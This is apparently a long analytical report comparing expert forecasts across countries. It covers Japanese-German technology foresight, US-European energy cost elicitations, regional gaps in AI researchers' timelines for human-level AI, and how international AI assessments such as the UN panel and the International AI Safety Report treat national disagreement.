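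The list also leaves out some real disagreements because the questionnaire's time scale stopped at 2020. Japanese experts forecast small vehicles that carry people between high-rise buildings through air corridors for 2011, while most German experts did not expect them before 2020. The limit capped the recorded gap at 11.5 years, too small for the top ten. Kuwahara and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Germany having fewer high-rise buildings. Without the limit, the list might therefore include more disagreements explained by national need.

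### Energy costs in the United States and Europe

The Japanese-German report compares only two medians per topic. Researchers can learn more from statistical methods when they have each expert's answers and know where that expert works. The best data of this kind come from *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or numerical estimates from experts. In energy studies, experts usually give three estimates of a future cost: a middle one, a low one with a 10 per cent chance that the real cost will be lower, and a high one with a 10 per cent chance that it will be higher.

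In *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy*, Anadon, Bosetti and colleagues surveyed 30 American and 30 European nuclear experts online in 2010, asking what reactors would cost to build in 2030, excluding interest. For designs already on sale, the two groups gave similar estimates, mostly between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt of capacity. But the Europeans all expected the next generation of reactors to cost more than current designs, while some Americans were optimistic about the cost and others pessimistic.

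The difference may arise because the experts expected these reactors to be ready at different times. Almost three quarters of the Americans expected some next-generation designs to be fully commercial by 2030, while more than half of the Europeans did not expect Europe's main project to be commercial until after 2035. In April 2011, 18 of the experts met in Venice for a day and a half to compare answers, but few changed their estimates, so sharing information and arguments did little to remove the disagreement.

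The make-up of the two groups also affected the comparison. Ten of the Americans but only four of the Europeans worked or had worked in industry. Industry experts' estimates were on average $458 per kilowatt higher than those of experts in public institutions, while academics' estimates were $900 lower. In a group of 30, the six extra industry experts would raise the American average by about $90 if they replaced public-sector experts, or $270 if they replaced academics. Comparing the two groups' averages directly would therefore make the Americans look slightly less optimistic than Europeans in similar jobs.

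#### Separating region from employer

A regression can allow for such differences by estimating several effects at once. Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined the American and European surveys with a smaller American one. This gave them 393 cost estimates from 67 experts. In simplified form, their model is

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(research budget) + c × US + d × industry + e × public + other terms.

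"US" is 1 for an expert in the United States and 0 for one in Europe. The other two labels are also 1 or 0, and academics are 0 on both. c therefore measures the difference between Americans and Europeans who have the same type of employer and judge the same type of reactor with the same research budget.

They found c = −0.220 and read it as American estimates being about 22 per cent lower, but the exact conversion is e^(−0.220) = 0.80, or 20 per cent lower. Employer had a larger effect. Compared with academics, industry experts gave estimates roughly a third higher, and public-sector experts about 14 per cent higher.

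Anadón and colleagues suggest that Europeans were more pessimistic because they had recently built reactors that went over budget. This fits the idea that people close to the work also see what fails. But the overruns were on current designs, for which the two groups' unadjusted estimates had been similar. For this explanation to hold, the overruns would have had to affect Europeans' expectations about newer designs more than their expectations about current ones.

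The region effect could also have come from the surveys themselves. Harvard University ran the larger American survey, and Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, an Italian research institute, ran the European one. The two were similar, but experts answered only their own region's survey, so c measures the effects of region and survey together. The 393 estimates are also less informative than they seem, because each expert gave several and the main model treats their errors as independent. Even with region, employer and reactor type included, the model accounted for only 23 per cent of the variation (adjusted R²), so most of the disagreement was between experts whom the model treats as alike.

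#### Solar, wind and other technologies

If Europeans were simply more cautious than Americans, they should also have been more pessimistic about solar power. In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues pooled five surveys of future solar costs from 2007 to 2011. Their main models used 178 estimates from 39 experts. They found no difference between the Americans' and Europeans' middle estimates. In some models, the Europeans' low cost estimates were about a third lower than the Americans', so the Europeans were more hopeful about a breakthrough.

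Europe's generous subsidies for solar power could explain the European experts' optimism. By 2012, Europe was producing more than ten times as much solar electricity as the United States. But the surveys also asked different questions. The Europeans estimated the cost of electricity directly, while most Americans estimated inputs such as the price and efficiency of a panel, from which analysts calculated the cost. Verdolini and colleagues note that asking about each input separately may make experts more careful. The regression can't separate the effect of subsidies from that of question format because only one of the five surveys was European.

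Survey method had a much larger effect than region. Experts interviewed in person gave middle estimates about 60 per cent lower than those who answered online. But this gap may partly reflect other differences between the surveys, since only five teams had run them.

The largest pooled study, *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016), standardised surveys about nuclear, solar, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. The final version covers 169 experts in 16 surveys. In the version before peer review, which analysed 742 estimates, Europeans' uncertainty ranges were 12 per cent narrower than Americans'. Biofuels accounted for most of this difference. In-person interviews widened the ranges by 33 per cent. Europeans were also more pessimistic than Americans about the best case for biofuels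 and electricity from biomass, the reverse of the solar result.

Since the direction of the difference depends on the technology, a general European or American outlook is unlikely to be the main cause. Local experience fits the results better, but other explanations remain possible because the surveys differed. Nemet and colleagues call for experiments in which Americans and Europeans answer the same questions.

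A survey on wind power came closer to that design. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016), in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, gave the same online questionnaire to experts around the world, and 163 replied. Of these, 104 knew the North American market and 110 knew the European one, including some who knew both. Each expert judged a typical project in the region they knew best.

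Expected percentage cost reductions differed only slightly by region, although current costs varied, as Wiser said in Greentech Media's *Think Wind Power Is Cheap Now?*. The type of expert mattered more, at least for floating offshore turbines. A group of 22 leading experts expected the costs of these turbines to fall by 38 per cent by 2030, while the other respondents expected a fall of 15 per cent.

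This is some evidence that part of the American-European difference in other studies came from using separate surveys. It is not conclusive, because wind power has large international suppliers, so experts in many countries may see the same prices. Wiser and colleagues also grouped people by the region they knew, which may not be where they grew up.

### Which panel was right?

The Japanese institute's check on its early surveys only partly answers the question, but it shows that success varied by field. Yokoo reports that topics in medicine, the life sciences and the environment came true relatively often, and those in energy and transport less often. The fifth survey had 46 life-science topics forecast for after 2010, and reviewers judged that 29 of them had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came true ahead of their forecast dates.

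Japanese life scientists therefore seem to have been too pessimistic, and German ones probably were too, since their average forecast date was about the same. But the reviewers were generous, counting the brain basis of human emotion as partly explained eight years before its forecast date.

The national forecasts can be checked against what happened on two topics. German experts expected a worldwide digital telephone network in 2001 and Japanese experts expected it in 2004, but reviewers in 2009 found that it had not come about because another technology had taken its place. Experts in both countries gave dates between 2007 and 2011 for preventing the spread of cancer. In Japan's ninth survey, experts expected a drug for this by 2023 and its general use by 2032, so all the earlier panels were probably too early by more than a decade.

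The German panel forecast satellite positioning for 1993, and the Japanese panel forecast it for 1998. The American GPS network began initial operation in December 1993 and reached full operation in 1995. The German date was almost exactly right if the event is initial operation, but both dates were too early if it is the point at which most cars or phones had a receiver.

The German experts may have had better information, especially since they answered about a year after the Japanese, when more satellites were in orbit. Or they may have estimated when the satellites would be in place, while the Japanese estimated when everyday use would begin. Either explanation would account for the Germans' correct answer.

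Forecasts of energy costs are easier to check because prices are on record. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked past forecasts for six technologies against costs in 2019. Simple models that assume costs fall by a fixed percentage, either each year or each time total production doubles, did better than experts. Nearly all the forecasts, from both experts and models, underestimated progress.

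Agreement between panels does not guarantee that their forecasts are accurate. In the 2015 wind power survey, experts from different regions agreed closely, but five years later costs had fallen far more than they had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. The 140 experts in the follow-up survey expected future costs to be half what the earlier group had forecast, as Berkeley Lab's *Experts' Predictions for Future Wind Energy Costs Drop Significantly* (2021) reports. For nuclear power, nobody can yet say whether the Americans or the Europeans were closer, because their estimates are for 2030.

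### Why accuracy does not reveal the cause

When two panels err in the same direction, the more extreme one looks better informed, whatever its reasons. The Japanese doctors came closest on cancer because they gave the latest date. Similarly, if solar costs fell faster than almost everyone expected, the Europeans' low estimates would be closer to the truth than the Americans', whether the Europeans had learned from their subsidised market or had merely answered a different kind of question.

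A panel's forecast can also be accurate for a different event from the one the question meant. The German date for "flying boats" probably referred to hydrofoils, so checking it against hydrofoil services would confirm it without showing that the panel understood seaplanes.

Different forecast dates can both be right if they describe different countries. For example, ferry networks could have spread in Japan in 2005 and in Germany in 2019. Yokoo lists routine organ transplants among the Japanese forecasts that failed for social reasons, although transplants were already common in Europe.

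Comparing forecasts with outcomes over many topics could show whether a leading country's experts have better information, which should make their forecasts more accurate, or are promoting a national industry, which should make them too early. This requires knowing when each forecast development actually happened in each country, which the Japanese reviewers often could not establish.

Another approach is to ask experts for judgments they can make more reliably than cost forecasts. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each needed customising, then used the answers to estimate how fast its cost would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. The same questions could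 help explain why national panels' forecasts differ. If two panels describe a technology in the same way but expect it in different years, they probably disagree about plans, needs or general outlook rather than the engineering.

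## How AI researchers' forecasts differ by region

In 2016, machine-learning researchers who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The Japanese-German survey could not have recorded this 44-year gap, because its time scale covered only 35 years. Later surveys of AI researchers have found a smaller gap in the same direction, though few publish results by region.

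### The gap of 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey by a team led by Katja Grace, who wrote to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies. The team asked when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it. They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were all forecasting the same event, which could happen anywhere in the world.

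National needs should hardly matter for such a question. The respondents also published at the same conferences and presumably read many of the same papers, so if shared news makes forecasts alike, theirs should have been close. But the median forecast was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents.

The team's method of calculating group dates may have widened the gap. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent as the group's date. A few firm sceptics can make that date much later. If two experts see a 60 per cent chance of HLMI within 30 years and a third sees none, the average is 40 per cent, so the group's date is more than 30 years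 away even though two of the three expect HLMI sooner.

The team also ran a regression on each person's own median date, which makes it less vulnerable to this problem. It controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question. North American dates were about 2.9 times as far in the future as Asian ones (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 4.3), so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. European dates were about 1.7 times as far in the future as Asian ones.

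### Upbringing, workplace or industry

Region here means where someone took their first degree, which the team used as a stand-in for country of origin. Many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia by 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) warn in *Forecasting AI Progress* that this stand-in can put up to 20 per cent of people in the wrong country.

If workplace alone shaped the forecasts, the researchers who had stayed in Asia would have had to forecast much less than 30 years for the whole Asian-educated group's forecast to be 30. That is possible, but their forecasts need not have been so extreme if upbringing or early training shaped them.

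Differences in national industry don't explain the gap well. If experts in leading countries expected success sooner, the American dates should have been early, because the United States was a leader in AI research. The late American dates fit better with the opposite argument, that people close to the work see what fails. But Chinese graduates in American laboratories would have seen the same failures.

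The published tables do not compare Asian-educated researchers in America with those who stayed in Asia, which would be a better test.

The 2016 survey also asked when machines could take over particular jobs. The regional gap varied a lot from job to job, whereas general optimism should bring every date forward by a similar proportion. The table gives the forecast number of years from 2016 until machines would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each job.

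| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Researchers educated in Asia and North America gave almost the same date for the automation of truck driving, but the North American group expected retail sales to take twice as long to automate as the Asian group did. Researchers educated in Europe gave the earliest date for their own job. These mixed results count against a uniform cultural habit of forecasting early or late. However, only about 100 people answered the question about all occupations, probably including around 30 from Asia and 25 from North America, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

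### Whether the gap lasted

Researchers repeated the survey three times, changing the questions or the population slightly each time. They have published regional results for only two of the repeats.

| Survey year | Respondents | Even chance of human-level AI, all respondents | Published difference by region of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Asia 30 years, North America 74 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Asian dates 49 per cent closer than North American ones |
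| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | None |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Asian dates 11 years earlier than all others |

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding definition, which required machines to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 49 per cent figure seems to come from reading a regression coefficient directly as a percentage. In the model that includes only personal characteristics, the coefficient for Asia is −0.472. Converted exactly, this gives e^(−0.472) = 0.62, so Asian-educated researchers expected a wait about 38 per cent shorter than North American-educated ones did.

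Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the 2019 result to add that it would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. They tested many characteristics at once, which made it more likely that at least one would look important by chance. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but it deserves more weight because the 2016 survey had already found a difference in the same direction.

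In the same terms, the 2016 regression put Asian waiting times 65 per cent below North American ones. The fall from 65 to 38 per cent suggests the gap narrowed, but the samples were small enough that chance could just about explain the change.

The regional mix of a sample can also affect its overall forecast date. When Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again, 14 per cent of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29 per cent of those who did not reply. A sample with fewer Asian-educated members will tend to give later dates, regardless of progress in AI.

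The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), run by the research group AI Impacts, repeated nearly all of the 2016 questions but does not break down its results by region. AI Impacts also warns against comparing most of the figures with those from 2019, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions in the 2019 survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey in the series, which in 2023 invited researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the other respondents did.

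The 11-year gap in 2023 and the 44-year gap in 2016 are not directly comparable, because the 2023 comparison group includes Europeans, whose dates in 2016 fell between the Asian and North American ones. Applying the 2016 regression to that year's mix of respondents gives a gap of very roughly 27 years between Asia and everyone else, so the gap seems to have more than halved by 2023.

The gap in years fell partly because the forecast for all respondents was only 24 years away by 2023, which left less room for a difference. With an 11-year gap around that date, other researchers expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as Asian-educated ones, compared with about 1.9 times in 2016, so the gap may have changed little in proportion.

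### Wording moved the date further than region

In 2016 the team instead asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a set of tasks, so this "full automation of labour" should arrive at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The answers were 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. This 77-year difference is larger than the 44-year gap between regions on HLMI.

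Changing the question had a similar effect in later surveys by Grace and colleagues. In the 2022 survey, respondents forecast HLMI by 2060 and full automation by 2164. In the 2023 survey, the dates were 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents put full automation so much later than HLMI. Respondents answered questions about particular jobs before forecasting full automation, which may have made them think of difficulties. Some may also have imagined companies replacing their workers, although the question was about feasibility.

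If one team had asked Asian-educated researchers about occupations in 2016 and another had asked North American-educated researchers about tasks, the first would have reported a forecast of 104 years and the second 74. The North Americans would have seemed more optimistic.

Each group's forecasts are also inconsistent. Researchers educated in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years but to replace AI researchers only after 109. Researchers educated in North America gave 74 and 124 years. Different people answered the two questions, and the job forecasts come from small samples, but contradictions this large suggest that few respondents had a settled date in mind.

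Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the years by which high-level machine intelligence would exist with a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist after a certain number of years. The first form produced a date 17 years away and the second a date 34 years away, which is proportionally a bigger difference than the one between regions.

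The team assigned the questions at random, so wording is unlikely to have caused the regional gap on any one question. But its effect could have depended on how people tend to answer. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to mean "I have no idea" will seem to expect HLMI early if the question names a fairly near year. If this habit is more common among people educated in one region, the regional gap should differ between the two forms of the question. None of the published results give the gap separately for each form.

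### Surveys and interviews inside China

Conference surveys reach only those Chinese researchers who publish at international venues. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) surveyed a broader group about "strong AI", meaning AI that can do everything people can, or more. They collected 1,032 responses between May and July 2021, partly by sharing the questionnaire on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Only about 29 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, so this was not an expert panel.

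Most respondents did not expect strong AI before 2050. Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese forecasts are somewhat later than foreign ones, which would reverse the 2016 result. They point out that 89 per cent of all respondents chose a date up to and including "after 2120", while the 90 per cent date for AI experts in an earlier survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh was 2109.

This comparison does not work because the 89 per cent is the share of people who picked any date at all, however distant, while Walsh's 2109 appears to be the year by which a typical expert was 90 per cent sure. The most popular single answer in the Chinese survey, 2050, is a better guide. It is close to the 2044 implied by the Chinese figure in the 2016 survey and far from the American 2092, although many Chinese respondents chose dates well after 2050.

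*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about the idea that AI could speed up its own development until progress becomes explosive. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought this was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. Interviewees described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, and one PhD student contrasted it with the "completely different mindset" of Silicon Valley.

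The paper calls its international comparisons speculative because they rest on so little data. If the comparisons are right, they would fit an explanation based on workplace, since newcomers to Silicon Valley can pick up its mindset. They do not contradict the early dates Asian respondents gave for HLMI, because someone can expect human-level machines in 30 years and still doubt that progress would then speed up dramatically.

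### What researchers fear

There is less evidence on risk than on dates, and the regional differences are smaller. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. The median for "extremely good" was 15 per cent among researchers educated in Asia and 10 per cent among those educated in North America. The medians for "on balance bad" were 10 and 15 per cent respectively. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent in both groups.

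Answers to a separate question, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, seemed to show the opposite. The median was 10 per cent for researchers educated in Asia and 5 per cent for those educated in North America or Europe. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. The regional difference was also barely larger than the one between people who had thought a lot about the question (9 per cent) and those who had thought little about it (5 per cent).

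*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise finds that the experts who know least about AI safety research worry least about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people more concerned, or concerned people may read more about it. If familiarity with AI safety varies by country, it could produce regional differences in concern that have little to do with culture. It is a weaker explanation for differences in forecast dates, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with AI safety and the forecast year for human-level AI.

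The format of a question about risk can greatly change the answers. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk to humans, and 68 per cent of their Chinese respondents agreed, though AI specialists were less likely to agree than others. Among the 63 respondents who held honours from Chinese scientific societies or a leading AI institute, 72 per cent agreed. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3 per cent named existential risk.

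These figures are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction can agree that the risk exists and still worry more about fraud. But comparing the 68 per cent with the 3 per cent would wrongly suggest that Chinese experts were over 20 times as worried as those elsewhere.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Respondents worked in 92 countries, including the United States (25 per cent), Britain (11 per cent) and China (8 per cent). The most common worries were malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs, though none exceeded 11 per cent. The team also checked researchers working in Britain separately and found no substantial differences on any major issue.

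That result is useful because it concerns the country where researchers work, which the conference surveys left out. However, one country is a limited test, and the survey was only in English, so it may have missed Chinese researchers who work mainly in Chinese.

The most detailed ranking of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi survey that asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The panel estimated that, without new measures to reduce them, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than extinction.

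Of the panel members who gave their region, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe, 17 in Asia and 2 in Africa. Saeri and colleagues report the answers for the panel as a whole, and a separate average for the Asian members would be imprecise anyway. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a risk the panel rated among the most severe, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5 per cent, give or take about five points. The 17 Asian members are a sixteenth of the panel, so the margin around their average would be about four times as wide, or 19 points either way.

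### Researchers are not the public

Public attitudes to AI differ far more by country than researchers' attitudes seem to. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but less than 45 per cent of Americans, thought AI did more good than harm. The article also warns that outsiders can mistake fear for optimism among people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s.

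Public trust in AI regulation varies even more by country. In an international Pew Research Center survey, 89 per cent of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent in the United States and 22 per cent in Greece.

None of this shows what AI researchers in those countries think. In Britain, 57 per cent of the public thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, compared with 87 per cent of researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' international sample. British researchers hardly differed from that sample, so on this question their views were closer to those of researchers abroad than to those of the British public.

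Corvino and Li (2024), in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. They found that 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, which is close to the figure for the Chinese public. Some of these students will become researchers, but their answers are no substitute for a survey of Chinese experts.

### Which region was nearer the truth?

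Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet. The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, but the published forecasts for these are not split by region. The job forecasts are split by region, but both regions' dates for truck drivers fall around 2026, so the outcome could not show which region was more accurate. For retail sales, the Asian date was 2026 and the North American date was 2036. Checking these would take a careful assessment of whether machines can now do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, which the surveys do not include.

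Zhang and colleagues checked the milestone forecasts for all respondents together. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to beat professional testers at Atari games in 2033, and it did so in 2020. It beat top poker players in 2019, two years earlier than they had expected. But they had expected about four milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and only these two were. The margin of error on that forecast ran from one to seven, so two was consistent with it.

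More recent misses were mostly underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one edition of the test soon after the survey closed.

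Researchers' HLMI forecasts have also moved towards the earlier end of the regional range. In 2016, Asian-educated researchers forecast 2046 and North American-educated researchers forecast 2090. In 2023, the combined forecast of all respondents was 2047.

This favours the Asian-educated group only weakly, because the group with the earliest dates looks most accurate whenever everyone forecasts too late. Accuracy on small milestones also might not carry over to HLMI. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between individuals' dates for milestones and their dates for human-level AI.

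### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected it in 2047.

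These dates are not directly comparable with the HLMI forecasts. The panel's definition covers only work that is mainly non-physical, and AI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that this has happened.

The institute publishes separate figures for experts, superforecasters and the public, but none by country. In any case, regional differences could explain only part of the variation in forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's account of its first surveys, attributes about half of that variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

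Region may matter more for some of the panel's other questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated how likely it was that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, and that any of the ten largest economies would become authoritarian. An expert in Beijing and one in Washington would bring different local knowledge to these questions, and perhaps have different reasons to answer cautiously. Results by country would therefore be more informative for these questions than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), if the panel included enough experts from each country.

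## How international scientific assessments treat national disagreement

A survey keeps each expert's answer, so analysts can sort them by country afterwards. In an international assessment, experts from many countries review the research and write one text together for governments. If a Chinese and an American author disagree about how fast AI will improve, readers may see a range, a vague sentence or a footnote, or they may never learn of the disagreement. How the text treats the disagreement depends largely on who picks the experts, who writes and who decides the final wording.

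The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February and grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In July, a panel of 40 experts released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The older model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

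### Who chooses, who writes and who approves

Governments have the largest role in the IPCC. They help decide what it examines, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). A plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, authors' roles and approval. Governments go through the summary line by line (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*).

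National governments have little control over the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and decides the final wording, under rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Britain commissioned the report and will provide its secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home.

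Governments appoint the UN Panel's members but do not approve its text. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires an open call for candidates. The Secretary-General then recommends 40 of them for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and they serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. Newsday reported more than 2,600 candidates. The members had full discretion over the content, and UN staff helped with drafting.

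| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Governments appoint the leadership | Governments nominate advisers, and the chair appoints writers | The Secretary-General recommends members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Writing | Experts | About 30 writers, led by the chair | The 40 members |
| Final wording | Governments, for the summary | The chair | The members |
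| Time | Six to seven years | About a year | A report every year; the first took three months |

### Where the experts come from

The UN Panel includes people from far more of the world than the surveys of AI researchers do. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, while only two of the 272 participants in the Delphi survey of AI risks said they were in Africa.

However, the list shows the members' nationality, not where they work. The two American members are both academics, one of them retired, but Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company, so those four must be listed under other countries. If workplace shapes forecasts more than upbringing does, the Panel's opinions are less varied than its nationalities suggest. The surveys of AI researchers could not show which matters more.

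The limit of two members per nationality keeps large countries from dominating. It also means that Americans and Chinese hold only four of the 40 seats, although companies in their countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If those four disagreed with everyone else about the pace of progress, they would be outnumbered 36 to four.

The International AI Safety Report draws its writers from a narrower group of countries than its advisers. Nearly all of the 33 listed writers give an employer in Europe or North America, and about a third work for American institutions. An exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. The advisory panel includes nominees from Kenya, Indonesia, Brazil and China, but their role is to comment on drafts, and the writers use their comments "where appropriate".

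The two groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and two more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the argument that governments must decide before the evidence is complete. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

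A wider range of members does not widen the research they review. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel to summarise existing studies, and the Panel's members note that studies of AI's effects come mostly from high-income, English-language settings. A Ugandan member can warn that a finding may not hold in Uganda, but if nobody has studied the question there, she has no local evidence to cite.

### Disagreement about the speed of progress

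The Safety Report describes three plausible paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically" if AI begins to speed up AI research. The passage gives no probability for any of these paths. Nearly every expert can accept this wording, because those who expect a plateau and those who expect dramatic acceleration can both agree that the other outcome is plausible. However, a minister who reads the passage does not learn how many experts expect each path.

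Bengio writes in his foreword that the 2026 edition uses work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. The institute asks survey respondents for probabilities but does not publish the results by country, so an assessment that relies on those results cannot show national differences.

The UN Panel takes a firmer view of recent progress, which it says "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". It lists self-improving AI agents and exponential acceleration of the technology among possible long-term developments, but gives no dates or probabilities. It also says that "some forecasters" expect AI-written code to speed up further advances, but does not report what other forecasters think. In the interviews described in the previous section, people reported widespread scepticism about such acceleration in China, Germany and Britain.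 The Panel has two Chinese members, two German members and one British member, but readers cannot tell whether any of them shared that scepticism.

The Panel writes that forecasts of AI's economic effects "span an order of magnitude". Cautious economists expect AI to add, over ten years, less than 1 per cent to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital). Others expect GDP to be 5 to 7 per cent higher after ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

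To anchor this range, the Panel uses a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, whose median forecast for the United States was 1.2 per cent a year by 2030. The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as total productivity growth. If the main text is right, AI would add about 6 per cent in five years, more than six times what the cautious economists expect in ten. If the footnote is right, the figure includes growth unrelated to AI, so it cannot be compared with the other estimates.

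According to the same footnote, most of the variation among the survey's experts remained even when they all assumed the same speed of AI progress, so they mainly disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology. Experts from different countries might reasonably differ on this, since hiring rules and industry structure vary between countries. But the Panel does not break down the survey results or its own members' views by country.

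### Disagreement about harms

The Panel does compare countries when it discusses data on jobs. It cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions.

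The two results are not enough to support that conclusion. The American figure covers young workers in particular occupations, while the Panel describes the Danish result as a near-zero effect on the whole economy. The difference could therefore come from which workers were studied rather than from Danish institutions, just as two national panels can differ because they answered different questions. Applying the American method to young Danish workers in the same occupations would be a fairer test.

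For some harms, the Panel lists what it cannot yet conclude. Its members think AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the size of the risk is "poorly understood". The evidence gaps listed also include productivity, jobs, environmental costs and whether governance measures work. The list helps readers separate settled questions from open ones, but it does not identify cases where experts disagree despite plentiful evidence.

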